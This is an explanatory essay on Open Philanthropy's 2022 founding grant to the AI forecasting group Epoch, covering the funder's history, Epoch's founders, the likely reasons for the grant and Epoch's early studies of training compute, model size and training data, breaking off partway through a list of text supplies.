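# Open Philanthropy's 2022 Founding Grant to Epoch: Reasons, Research and Dispute

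## The grant, the funder and Epoch's founders

Epoch, now called Epoch AI, is a research organisation that gathers data on machine learning and uses it to forecast the course of AI. Seven people founded it in April 2022. In June 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave it a grant of $1,960,000. The grant is the oldest entry in Epoch AI's *Our funding*, a list of donations of $70,000 or more, and the next entry dates from February 2023.

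The money came as general support, so Epoch could spend it on any of its work and did not have to deliver one agreed project. Open Philanthropy's public explanation, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, is three sentences long. It gives the amount, the programme that the grant fell under (potential risks from advanced AI), and a one-line description of Epoch's work, which was to investigate trends in machine learning and forecast the development of transformative AI. Epoch's launch announcement defined transformative AI as systems that could affect society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition depends on the size of a system's effect on society, not on how clever the system is or whether it resembles a human mind.

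### Why Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant

The grant page uses the word "recommended" for Open Philanthropy's role, which is accurate because its staff looked for, investigated and chose what to fund, but another body usually paid.

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends organisations with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, to look at giving opportunities of any kind. It partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017). The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017.

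The new organisation became a limited liability company, an odd choice for a body that gives money away. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, gave the reason. As a private foundation, Open Philanthropy could have offered a tax deduction to anyone who paid its running costs, but its staff would have had less freedom to spend time on opportunities outside the usual charitable category, such as an investment in a maker of plant-based meat. Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, thought the freedom worth more than the deduction. The company would "employ staff, not make grants directly", and would pass its recommendations to foundations and donor-advised funds. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor hands over the money, takes the tax deduction, and later advises the charity on where to send it.)

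Older Open Philanthropy text preserved on LittleSis, a database of links among powerful people and organisations, gives one such account, the Open Philanthropy Project fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, as the usual destination. The 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page puts the Good Ventures Foundation first in a longer list of payers. The page for the Epoch grant doesn't name the payer. Tuna and Moskovitz are still the most likely source, since they funded most of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking and covered its running costs. They were also closer to it than ordinary clients. Both sat on its board in 2017 and in 2025, and Good Ventures, which had no employees of its own, relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations.

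This closeness was part of the reason Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and was directing over $100 million a year from other donors. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes an earlier period when the staff worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organization, and the leadership wanted a name that would show other donors they were welcome.

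A second reason bears more directly on Epoch. The word "open" had stood partly for transparency, and in the early years the staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they could not keep this up as the organisation grew. In 2017 Karnofsky still promised to publish write-ups of many grants, including the reasoning and the reservations. The write-up of Epoch's grant, five years later, was three sentences long. My guess is that growth explains the brevity better than any reticence about Epoch in particular.

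### From a spreadsheet to an organisation

Epoch started as a spare-time project of Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos, who had known of each other since school. Sevilla, born in 1996, grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, near Madrid, and studied mathematics and computer engineering at the Complutense University. In his first year there, he gave a talk on rationality and AI at his old school, with Villalobos in the audience. Henshall (2024) traces Epoch back to that talk in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a profile for *Time*.

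In 2020 Sevilla began a PhD at the University of Aberdeen. According to his *cv*, a European Commission grant paid for it, and the subject was explainability in Bayesian networks, or how to make the conclusions of a certain kind of probability model understandable to people. This had little to do with forecasting, but pandemic restrictions kept him indoors with time to think about the future of AI, and he found that hardly anyone had measured its past progress. In an interview with Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, he recalled one post on AI and computing power that OpenAI had published in 2018, "but very little beyond that". He and Villalobos began going through important papers and writing down what each model had taken to train.

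They began with parameter counts, which were the easiest numbers to get. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and their count is a common measure of a model's size. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, an early call for help, Sevilla conceded that this was "hardly the most important metric" about a system; he would rather have known how much computation and data had gone into training. The pair already had more than 100 entries, which they believed to be the largest such collection. Their rules for inclusion were loose. A paper qualified if it had over 1,000 citations, if its system beat the previous best by more than 10% on some measure, or if it seemed historically important, which they admitted was subjective. They wanted at least one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main field, such as language, vision or games. Volunteers needed to spare an hour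 a week and be able to work out a parameter count from the design of an image-recognition network.

A later call for recruits accompanied the finished dataset, which by then covered 1952 to 2020 and had a third compiler, Juan Felipe Cerón. This time Sevilla asked recruits to attend weekly meetings, read the papers he assigned them and enter the details in a spreadsheet. He recommended the work as a first project for people interested in machine learning. By the end of 2021 the dataset had nine credited contributors, six of whom founded Epoch the following spring.

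The accounts of what happened next are not quite consistent. Henshall writes that Sevilla paused his PhD and then called for volunteers, who became the first Epoch team. Sevilla himself dates the pause to 2022, when most of the future founders had already joined the project. According to a correction to the *Time* article, he paused his PhD before the group published its findings. Those came out in February 2022, so if both dates are right, he paused it in the first weeks of that year, with a team in place and a paper nearly done. His decision therefore looks less risky than it does in the *Time* profile.

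*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one, and described how growth in training compute had sped up since the 1950s. The paper was well received and went viral in some parts of the internet. Epoch could soon cite coverage by the statistics site Our World in Data, *The Economist* and the OECD. Encouraged by this, Sevilla looked for philanthropic funding. In April 2022 the group held its first retreat, where they decided to form an organisation and picked its name with the help of a Twitter poll.

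Open Philanthropy was already funding Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's future director, at least two months before Epoch existed and four months before the June 2022 grant that began its support for the organisation. The paper's acknowledgements include the sentence "Jaime Sevilla is funded by the Open Philanthropy Project", but do not give the amount or terms.

### The seven founders in 2022

The launch announcement is still on Epoch's website, but Epoch has since updated the founders' biographies below it. They describe Lennart Heim, for example, as a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a post he took later. The February 2022 paper is more reliable because it lists six of the seven founders with their affiliations at the time.

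Sevilla and colleagues were spread over six institutions in four countries. Sevilla, who became Epoch's director, was nominally still at Aberdeen. Villalobos was at the Complutense in Madrid. Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and had done some of his work on the paper during a 2021 summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Marius Hobbhahn was at the University of Tübingen in Germany, and Anson Ho was at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, where he took a physics degree. By the launch, Ho had also written guides for Epoch to two existing forecasts of transformative AI, both long, technical models that few people had read closely.

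Tamay Besiroglu was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His biography on Epoch AI's page lists a past post at MIT's Future Tech Lab. It also describes the most varied career of the group, in which he led strategy at the forecasting platform Metaculus, consulted for the British government and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

The seventh founder, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, is not among the paper's authors. Epoch's page lists him as Edu Roldán, a software developer who maintains the website and helps with other programming so that his colleagues can focus on research. That description comes from the later biographies, and I know of nothing from 2022 that confirms it, though it fits a group that listed "software engineering" among its skills from the start.

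The founders had two outside advisers. Neil Thompson of MIT had studied deep learning's growing need for computing power, in work that the February paper cites. Tom Davidson researched AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, so the new organisation was taking advice from an employee of its main funder. Epoch was open about this, and listed Open Philanthropy among its close collaborators in the same announcement.

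The other close collaborator was Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its AI governance team worked with Epoch. Rethink Priorities was also Epoch's fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that receives money and handles administration for a project without its own legal entity. The grant page lists Epoch as the recipient, but under this arrangement the $1.96 million presumably went through Rethink Priorities' accounts.

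This was new work for Rethink Priorities, which was setting up a Special Projects team in the summer of 2022 to help start promising initiatives. Rethink Priorities (2022) described a full, invitation-only service that would let strong teams concentrate on their core work while someone else handled daily operations. It listed Epoch first among the projects it already supported, which also included a project on insect welfare and a training camp for Latin American students. Rethink Priorities also received money from Open Philanthropy, so Epoch's funder, its sponsor and one of its two advisers all belonged to the same small network.

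### What the money paid for

At its launch Epoch planned to hire for two to four full-time roles over the summer, at salaries from $60,000 for entry-level posts to $80,000 for senior ones, which was modest by the standards of the AI industry. By early 2023, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, it had 13 staff, many of them part-time, equivalent to about nine full-time employees. By then it was seeking more funding, about $2.64 million for October 2023 to September 2024 and $3.42 million for the following twelve months.

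The grant page lists no term, but those dates suggest that the first grant was meant to last sixteen months. If Epoch needed new money from October 2023, it expected the first grant to cover June 2022 through September 2023. Spread evenly over that period, $1.96 million comes to $122,500 a month, or roughly $1.5 million a year.

That looks affordable at the advertised salaries. Nine full-time jobs would cost between $540,000 and $720,000 a year, or $720,000 to $960,000 over sixteen months, which is less than half the grant. The true wage bill could be lower, because Epoch did not have nine full-time posts from the first day, or higher, because employers also pay taxes and benefits. Retreats, computing and administration would have used more of the grant.

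Open Philanthropy may instead have meant the grant to fund a smaller team for two years, at $980,000 a year, and Epoch may have grown faster than planned. The 2023–24 budget is consistent with this. It works out at $220,000 a month, which would have used up the first grant in under nine months. Sixteen months is better taken as Epoch's own expectation in early 2023 than as a term Open Philanthropy set in advance. Epoch never had to test that expectation, because Open Philanthropy made its next large grant in April 2023, when half a year of the sixteen months remained.

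## Why Open Philanthropy paid for AI forecasting: stated and inferred reasons

The only reason Open Philanthropy published for the grant is a category, potential risks from advanced AI. It didn't explain how better forecasts would reduce those risks. It mentioned no expected results, conditions, alternatives it had considered or doubts about the group. It also didn't name the grant investigator, the staff member responsible for looking into a possible grant.

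Open Philanthropy had given more detail about an earlier, smaller grant. In November 2020 it recommended $550,688 to MIT for research led by Neil Thompson, who later became one of Epoch's advisers. It named Luke Muehlhauser as the grant's investigator and listed the planned projects, which would study how better algorithms affect economic growth, how well machine learning methods perform and how much computing power they use, and what deep learning projects cost.

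### Why the explanation is so short

Open Philanthropy already had a policy of keeping most grant pages short. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that staff had stopped writing in detail about every grant because it took too much time. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts that only outlined the case for philanthropic spending on AI risk. He also warned that publicity could do harm in controversial fields, and gave the example of AI, where a funder might look alarmist to some people and technology-obsessed to others. A grant without a detailed write-up would normally still get a database entry with a link to its focus area, where readers could find the broader goals, and Epoch's page closely fits that description.

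The policy predates most of Open Philanthropy's growth, so growth can't fully explain why it gave only three sentences of explanation for the grant. The grant's modest size can't fully explain it either, because Open Philanthropy also wrote three sentences when it gave Thompson's group at MIT a further $13,277,348 over four years, almost seven times Epoch's sum.

Whoever chose Epoch probably didn't write the grant page. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted the text, the investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. Karnofsky's 2016 post mentions separate internal write-ups, in which programme staff recommended and explained grants to their colleagues. One probably exists for Epoch. Without it, the reasons have to be inferred from what Open Philanthropy's staff published about AI in general.

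### What the staff had written before June 2022

Muehlhauser led the grantmaking on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how AI affects society. He often couldn't tell whether a goal was good or bad. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) gives the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might increase it by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty" because the expected benefit might be positive or negative.

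Arithmetic shows why this matters to a funder. Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If half of that 60% is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units, or one unit per $100,000, and the grant may no longer be worth making.

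One response is to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty. Muehlhauser listed research on how AI may develop over time first among the things the governance programme tended to fund. He had found "data-informed analysis" of where AI might be heading helpful, including a 2020 paper by Thompson and others, and he hoped to fund more work like it. He wrote this about eighteen months before the Epoch grant.

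He was blunter in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), posted under the name lukeprog. He wrote that "we lack the strategic clarity and forecasting ability" to know which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with other experienced people and found very little consensus, even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. He also had trouble finding people to do research, because few shared his longtermism, the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and it was hard to define useful projects for those who didn't.

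Epoch's work answers this complaint fairly well. Counting the computation used to train a published model is an easily defined task, and Sevilla had been doing it with volunteers who needed no particular view of the far future. The research that had most informed Muehlhauser included *AI and Compute*, the OpenAI post that Sevilla remembered as nearly the only work of its kind. Someone with Muehlhauser's views would probably have welcomed a group that produced more of it, but it is unknown whether he had any part in the decision.

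The same post gives reasons for doubt. Muehlhauser stressed that the views were his own, and thought it unclear whether anyone can do long-range forecasting successfully. He and several others had tried to clarify AI strategy, with small results. Replying to Muehlhauser, a reader, weeatquince, said they had already seen impressive forecasting and trend analysis, and thought the neglected work was choosing intermediate goals. If that is right, Epoch was adding to the less neglected work. A precise date for transformative AI, for example, would not settle whether tighter regulation helps.

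Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, made a related argument in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), published in the same month as Sevilla and colleagues' paper on training compute. He wrote that good answers to certain hard questions would let funders do more, "including productively spending a lot more money". He estimated that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on such questions at organisations with more than one person, and hoped to explore whether Open Philanthropy could support more.

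Karnofsky's questions only partly match Epoch's work. Most are about how hard it is to make AI systems do what their designers intend, or about the value of different outcomes. His main list has no separate question about when transformative AI will arrive. The closest is whether to expect a fast or slow "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from significant to overwhelming capability. He thought an answer could shift a lot of money and talent between projects. He also asked how funders should invest their capital, and the arrival date would matter there.

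On 12 May 2022, a few weeks before the Epoch grant, Karnofsky and Berger (2022) published *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. They reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021 and aimed to roughly double that in 2022, so it needed more places to give money. Its "worldview investigations" team researched large, contested questions whose answers affect what Open Philanthropy funds. The team was examining what risks transformative AI might pose and what they meant for current priorities. Its recent work included a report by Tom Davidson on whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth.

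The review also counted the larger MIT grant among the major AI grants of 2021, although Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* dates the award to March 2022. Either way, Open Philanthropy had committed about $3.3 million a year to research on trends in AI and computing before it made the Epoch grant. This is the best evidence in the case because the money funded work very close to Epoch's. One of the MIT projects from 2020 involved gathering data on performance and computing use, much like the data in Sevilla's spreadsheet.

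If MIT was already gathering such data, it is unclear why Open Philanthropy paid a second group. It may have wanted people who would apply the data directly to transformative AI, or an independent check, or it may have thought Sevilla's team was good. It has published no comparison of the two groups.

Open Philanthropy did know Sevilla's team. It had recommended $42,000 to the charity AI Safety Support to scale up his research group, which studied trends in machine learning. The grant description doesn't mention Epoch, which suggests that the grant came before the group took that name in April 2022. It may be the support that Sevilla acknowledged in the February paper. If so, Open Philanthropy had funded a small trial and could read the results before making the June grant, which was nearly 47 times as large.

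### What Epoch could measure for Cotra's model

Open Philanthropy also had a more technical use for Epoch's numbers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, drafted a forecast of transformative AI known as "biological anchors". It got that name because she used biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs, to guess how much computation training a transformative system would take.

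Davidson describes the model's structure in Davidson, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. It begins with the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the system using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so Cotra spread her probability over a very wide range and kept some for the possibility that no amount would be enough. The requirement then falls each year as researchers find better algorithms. Meanwhile the largest affordable training run grows, because hardware gets cheaper and developers spend more. Transformative AI becomes possible in the first year *t* when

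spending(*t*) × operations per dollar(*t*) ≥ requirement in 2020 × 2^(−(*t* − 2020)/*h*)

where *h* is the number of years it takes better algorithms to halve the requirement. Each guess at the 2020 requirement gives a different year, and weighting the years by the probability of each guess gives a forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a text archived under the title *Open Philanthropy*, put the model's original answer at about 2050 and an updated one at about 2040.

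Epoch could measure much of this. Records of past models show how fast training runs have grown, price lists show how much computation a dollar buys, and comparisons of old and new methods show how quickly algorithms improve. Suppose, hypothetically, that the largest affordable training run is a million times too small, or about 20 doublings short, and spending stays flat. Davidson cites an Epoch estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and an OpenAI estimate that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubles every 16 months. Together these would close the gap in a little over 17 years. Epoch later estimated that image-recognition algorithms double their efficiency every 10 months, which would cut the wait to about twelve and a half years. That one better measurement would make the date almost five years earlier, if progress in image recognition is a fair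 guide to progress in general.

But the requirement itself matters more, and Epoch couldn't look it up. Davidson calls it the model's most subjective factor. His own median guess was 10^36 operations, but he also considered about 10^31, which is 100,000 times lower. At the rates in the example, that difference alone shifts the forecast by 10 to 14 years. Epoch's data could therefore improve the forecast considerably without making it reliable, and anyone at Open Philanthropy who knew Cotra's model would have known this.

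### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's model forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. Davidson, who was advising Epoch by its launch, studied how suddenly it would arrive. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His *Takeoff speeds report* explains that this matters for strategy because a fast takeoff leaves less time to notice warning signs or to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and makes it more likely that a single developer gets far ahead.

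Davidson changed Cotra's model in two main ways. He made the rate of improvement in algorithms and hardware depend on research spending, which he expected to rise as AI became more valuable, instead of holding it steady. He also had AI systems take over part of that research before they can do everything, which speeds up the development of their successors. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) as the 20% level. Crossing that gap would take a little under six years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold each year, which he thought possible. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at about 50%, and warned that his probabilities were not robust.

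According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch staff coded Davidson's model, ran the simulations and built a website where visitors can change the assumptions. One analysis there summarises 10,000 runs with different input values. Davidson thanked Sevilla and Eduardo Infante Roldán for the coding, which supports the later description of Infante Roldán as Epoch's software developer. Davidson also used Epoch's estimates of progress in hardware and algorithms as evidence.

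So Epoch did become a technical partner to Open Philanthropy's own researchers. But the report came out in 2023, and nothing published before the grant shows that Open Philanthropy was paying for help with it. The collaboration may have been planned from the start, or it may have grown out of Davidson's contact with Epoch.

### The wording of the next two grants

In February 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Epoch another $188,558, which it said was to support Epoch's "worldview investigations" related to AI. Open Philanthropy used the same term for its own research programme. No other grant text ties Epoch so directly to the questions Cotra and Davidson worked on, but this grant came eight months after the founding one. Open Philanthropy didn't say which investigations it had in mind.

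A second general-support grant followed in April 2023. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had described Epoch's work as "investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting the development of transformative artificial intelligence". In 2023 it added that the trend research was meant to help understand the pace of progress in AI. It also replaced "transformative" with "advanced" and added AI's "subsequent economic impacts" to what Epoch would help forecast. This last addition might reflect a wider research agenda, which Davidson's economic model would fit, or it might equally be an attempt to describe the same work more fully. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* repeats the 2023 wording almost unchanged.

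### How far the inference goes

Open Philanthropy had models that needed data, a record of paying for similar work, and people who wanted better forecasts. Epoch offered the data and took advice from one of those people. The grant therefore suited Open Philanthropy's agenda, but Open Philanthropy could have made it for some other reason.

The staff's essays don't establish why Open Philanthropy made the grant. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, which introduces the Cotra and Davidson reports among others, says that the organisation has no "institutional view" on AI and that its programme staff often disagree. Davidson's position as adviser meant that Open Philanthropy could learn about Epoch from someone who knew the work, but there is no public evidence that he recommended the grant or took part in the decision.

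Later accounts by the funder also reveal little about its reasons. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* leaves Epoch out of the year's highlighted AI grants, but $1.96 million was only about 0.3% of the more than $650 million recommended that year. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* says forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff speeds are valuable because they help society see what is coming. They wrote it after the release of ChatGPT and several years of rapid progress, so it's poor evidence of what anyone thought in June 2022.

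Open Philanthropy may have cared more about keeping Epoch's team together than about any particular forecast, a motive that fits the evidence almost as well. Muehlhauser's first complaint in 2021 was the shortage of people, and his programme also paid to build up the field by finding and supporting promising newcomers. Epoch's founders were mostly early in their careers and had already produced a widely read paper together. The form of the grant is also slight evidence for this motive, because Open Philanthropy chose general support when it could have paid for a defined set of measurements, as it had at MIT in 2020.

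## What Epoch's early research measured and found

Epoch launched with the aim of clarifying when and how transformative AI will arrive. It announced plans to gather data on the past two decades of machine learning, explain the trends and extrapolate them. It also planned to build forecasting models with methods from economics and statistics. Epoch wanted to use the measured trends as inputs for models like Cotra's and Davidson's, and to learn from building models which trends to measure next.

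Epoch's team published three large trend studies in 2022, years before it released GATE, its broad economic model of AI automation. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of its kind that it knew of, but still listed calibrating it with real-world data as future work.

### How to estimate training compute

Developers often release a model without disclosing how much computation its training took. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains two ways to estimate it, both adapted from OpenAI's *AI and Compute*. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

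The first method counts operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so reading the token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

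*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens in training, so

*C* ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

The second method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the training time by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips reach, known as utilisation. OpenAI reported that its Image GPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

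Epoch recommends the first method where possible, because utilisation is hard to guess. Published figures ranged from 25% for GPT-3 to 62% for a Google system. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. Chips work much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones (almost twelve times as fast in Epoch's averages for 2018), and papers often omit the format used. Epoch assumes 16-bit for large corporate models and usually 32-bit for the rest, partly because PhD students told Epoch that they didn't try to optimise their training runs.

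The formula also has weaknesses. Image-recognition networks reuse the same parameters many times, so they need more computation than 6*ND* implies. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* must count only those. The formula also omits the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The 6 is approximate too, since some of the guide's appendices still use an older ratio that would raise the result by a sixth.

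For the few models where Epoch could apply both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This suggests that the estimates for the final training run are roughly right, but neither method counts earlier trial runs, which developers seldom report.

### Three eras of training compute

Sevilla and colleagues relied on estimates of this kind in their study of 123 systems, which came out before the grant. They plotted the logarithm of each system's training compute against its publication date, fitted straight lines and converted the slopes into doubling times. To estimate the uncertainty, they redrew the sample 1,000 times and refitted the lines, multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for errors in it.

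| Period and group | Models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

Growth in the first era roughly matched Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though 19 models are limited evidence for a 58-year period. Growth sped up sharply around 2010 with the arrival of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The third era began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, when large companies began training some models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. Compute for regular-scale models kept growing at its earlier rate.

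OpenAI had found a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months, using 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their sample to nearly the same years, they got 3.7 months, so the two groups hardly disagreed about that period. The difference came from later models and from whether to treat the largest ones as a separate group.

The choice of starting date for the deep learning era barely changed the doubling time, which was 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012. Many accounts start the era in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips by then.

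The case for a separate large-scale group was weaker. The researchers picked its members by eye and afterwards found a statistical cut-off that gave the same list. Loosening the cut-off enlarged the group from 20 models to 32 but lengthened its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. In this test, they assumed that a separate group exists, but they said they weren't confident that it did. They also warned that its slower growth might be noise.

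The warning was justified. A forecaster in early 2022 who started from GPT-3 and applied the large-scale rate of 2.3× a year would have predicted about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch estimates that its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, over six times as much. The regular-scale rate would have given 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to that estimate.

In May 2024 Epoch AI redid the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It dropped the old cut-off and defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when released. Frontier compute had grown 5.3× a year since 2010 (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7), slowing to 4.2× after about 2018. The 4.2× figure excludes two versions of AlphaGo, whose training went mostly on simulated games; including them lowers it to 3.3×. Epoch chose 4–5× a year as its summary figure and baseline for forecasts.

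The current figure is at the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models since 2020 at 5× a year (90% interval 4× to 6×), a doubling every 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds, the September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* showed growth of 4.4× a year since 2010, very close to the 2022 estimate for regular-scale models.

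Epoch has published reasons to doubt that the trend will last. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of recent growth to longer training runs, and runs much longer than a year look unlikely. If that third disappeared and nothing replaced it, growth of 4.8× a year would fall to about 2.8×. Leading developers' computing power has also grown faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share of that supply within a few years, and their growth would then depend more on total production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing at 2.5× a year, half the rate of frontier training compute.

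### Model size and the parameter gap

Since compute depends on both model size and data, the team then studied each separately. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) covers 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022, four-fifths of them from after 2010. Parameter counts doubled about every 39 months until 2018. From 2018 to 2022, if a single trend fits all the models, they doubled every 4.2 months (interval 3.5 to 4.3).

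They doubted that it did. Since 2020 there had been many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but very few in between. The size of models below this gap doubled every 8 months, while the size of those above it showed no trend.

To test whether chance could produce such a gap, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that model size grows exponentially with random scatter, and simulated 238 models with the real publication dates. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, recording the widest gap with at least ten models on each side. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000. I think this overstates the case, because 10,000 runs can't directly measure a probability that small, and the simulation assumed one steady growth rate although the study had found a sharp change in 2018. For language models alone, the probability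 was 1 in 50, which is still suggestive.

The selection rules also made the gap look emptier. The dataset kept only the largest model from each paper, which excluded a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. It also left out a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that didn't meet the notability criteria. Villalobos and colleagues knew of both models and were still surprised that so few papers had a largest model in the gap.

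Epoch's researchers favoured two explanations for the gap in model sizes. The first was that a single machine with 8 or 16 graphics chips can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Larger models usually have to be split across machines, which takes a good deal of engineering, and a developer who has done that work may as well go far beyond 20 billion. But the practitioners they wrote to hadn't named this as a major factor in their decisions. The second explanation was competition. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so anyone trying to beat it started from a similar size. The researchers expected the gap to close within a couple of years.

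The growth in model size then reversed. OpenAI's largest models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, but Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. Neither company had published its model's size. Erdil, then at Epoch, inferred the sizes from speed and price, since a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 a second and cost $30 per million. He warned that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two.

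His main explanation was the surge in demand after ChatGPT. When running a model costs more than training it, a company is better off training a smaller model on more data than would otherwise be ideal. Companies had also learned to train small models on the output of large ones. Nor did a larger model always make a better product. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You said he believed OpenAI had found its large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

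Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. Epoch's November 2026 dashboard has no growth rate for parameters, so his estimates are the closest thing to a revision of the 2022 study. The consultancy Omdia found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). If so, the flat trend among the largest models in 2022 predicted later growth better than the 4.2-month doubling time did.

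### How much text is left

Epoch's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of text that people have produced. The largest language datasets held about 2 trillion words and doubled every 15.8 months.

They projected demand for data in two ways. The first continued the historical trend. The second combined Epoch's projections of future compute with a scaling law, an empirical rule for how performance depends on model size, data and compute. Under that rule, the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold rise in compute calls for ten times the data. The agenda intended compute trends to be used this way, as inputs to models of other trends.

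The supply of text was harder to estimate. For text of any quality, Villalobos and colleagues combined five rough models. One multiplied the number of internet users by an assumed 10,000 to 100,000 words per person per year. Another started from all human speech and guessed how much of it passes through digital devices. The combined estimate was 741 trillion words, with a 90% interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. The top of that range came from the two models the researchers trusted least, and reaching it would require something like recording everyone's calls and messages.

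Developers preferred high-quality text, meaning text that had passed some filter, such as peer review for a scientific paper or upvotes for a web page. For this the study counted what it could:

- books: 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, based partly on the number of e-books in large digital libraries
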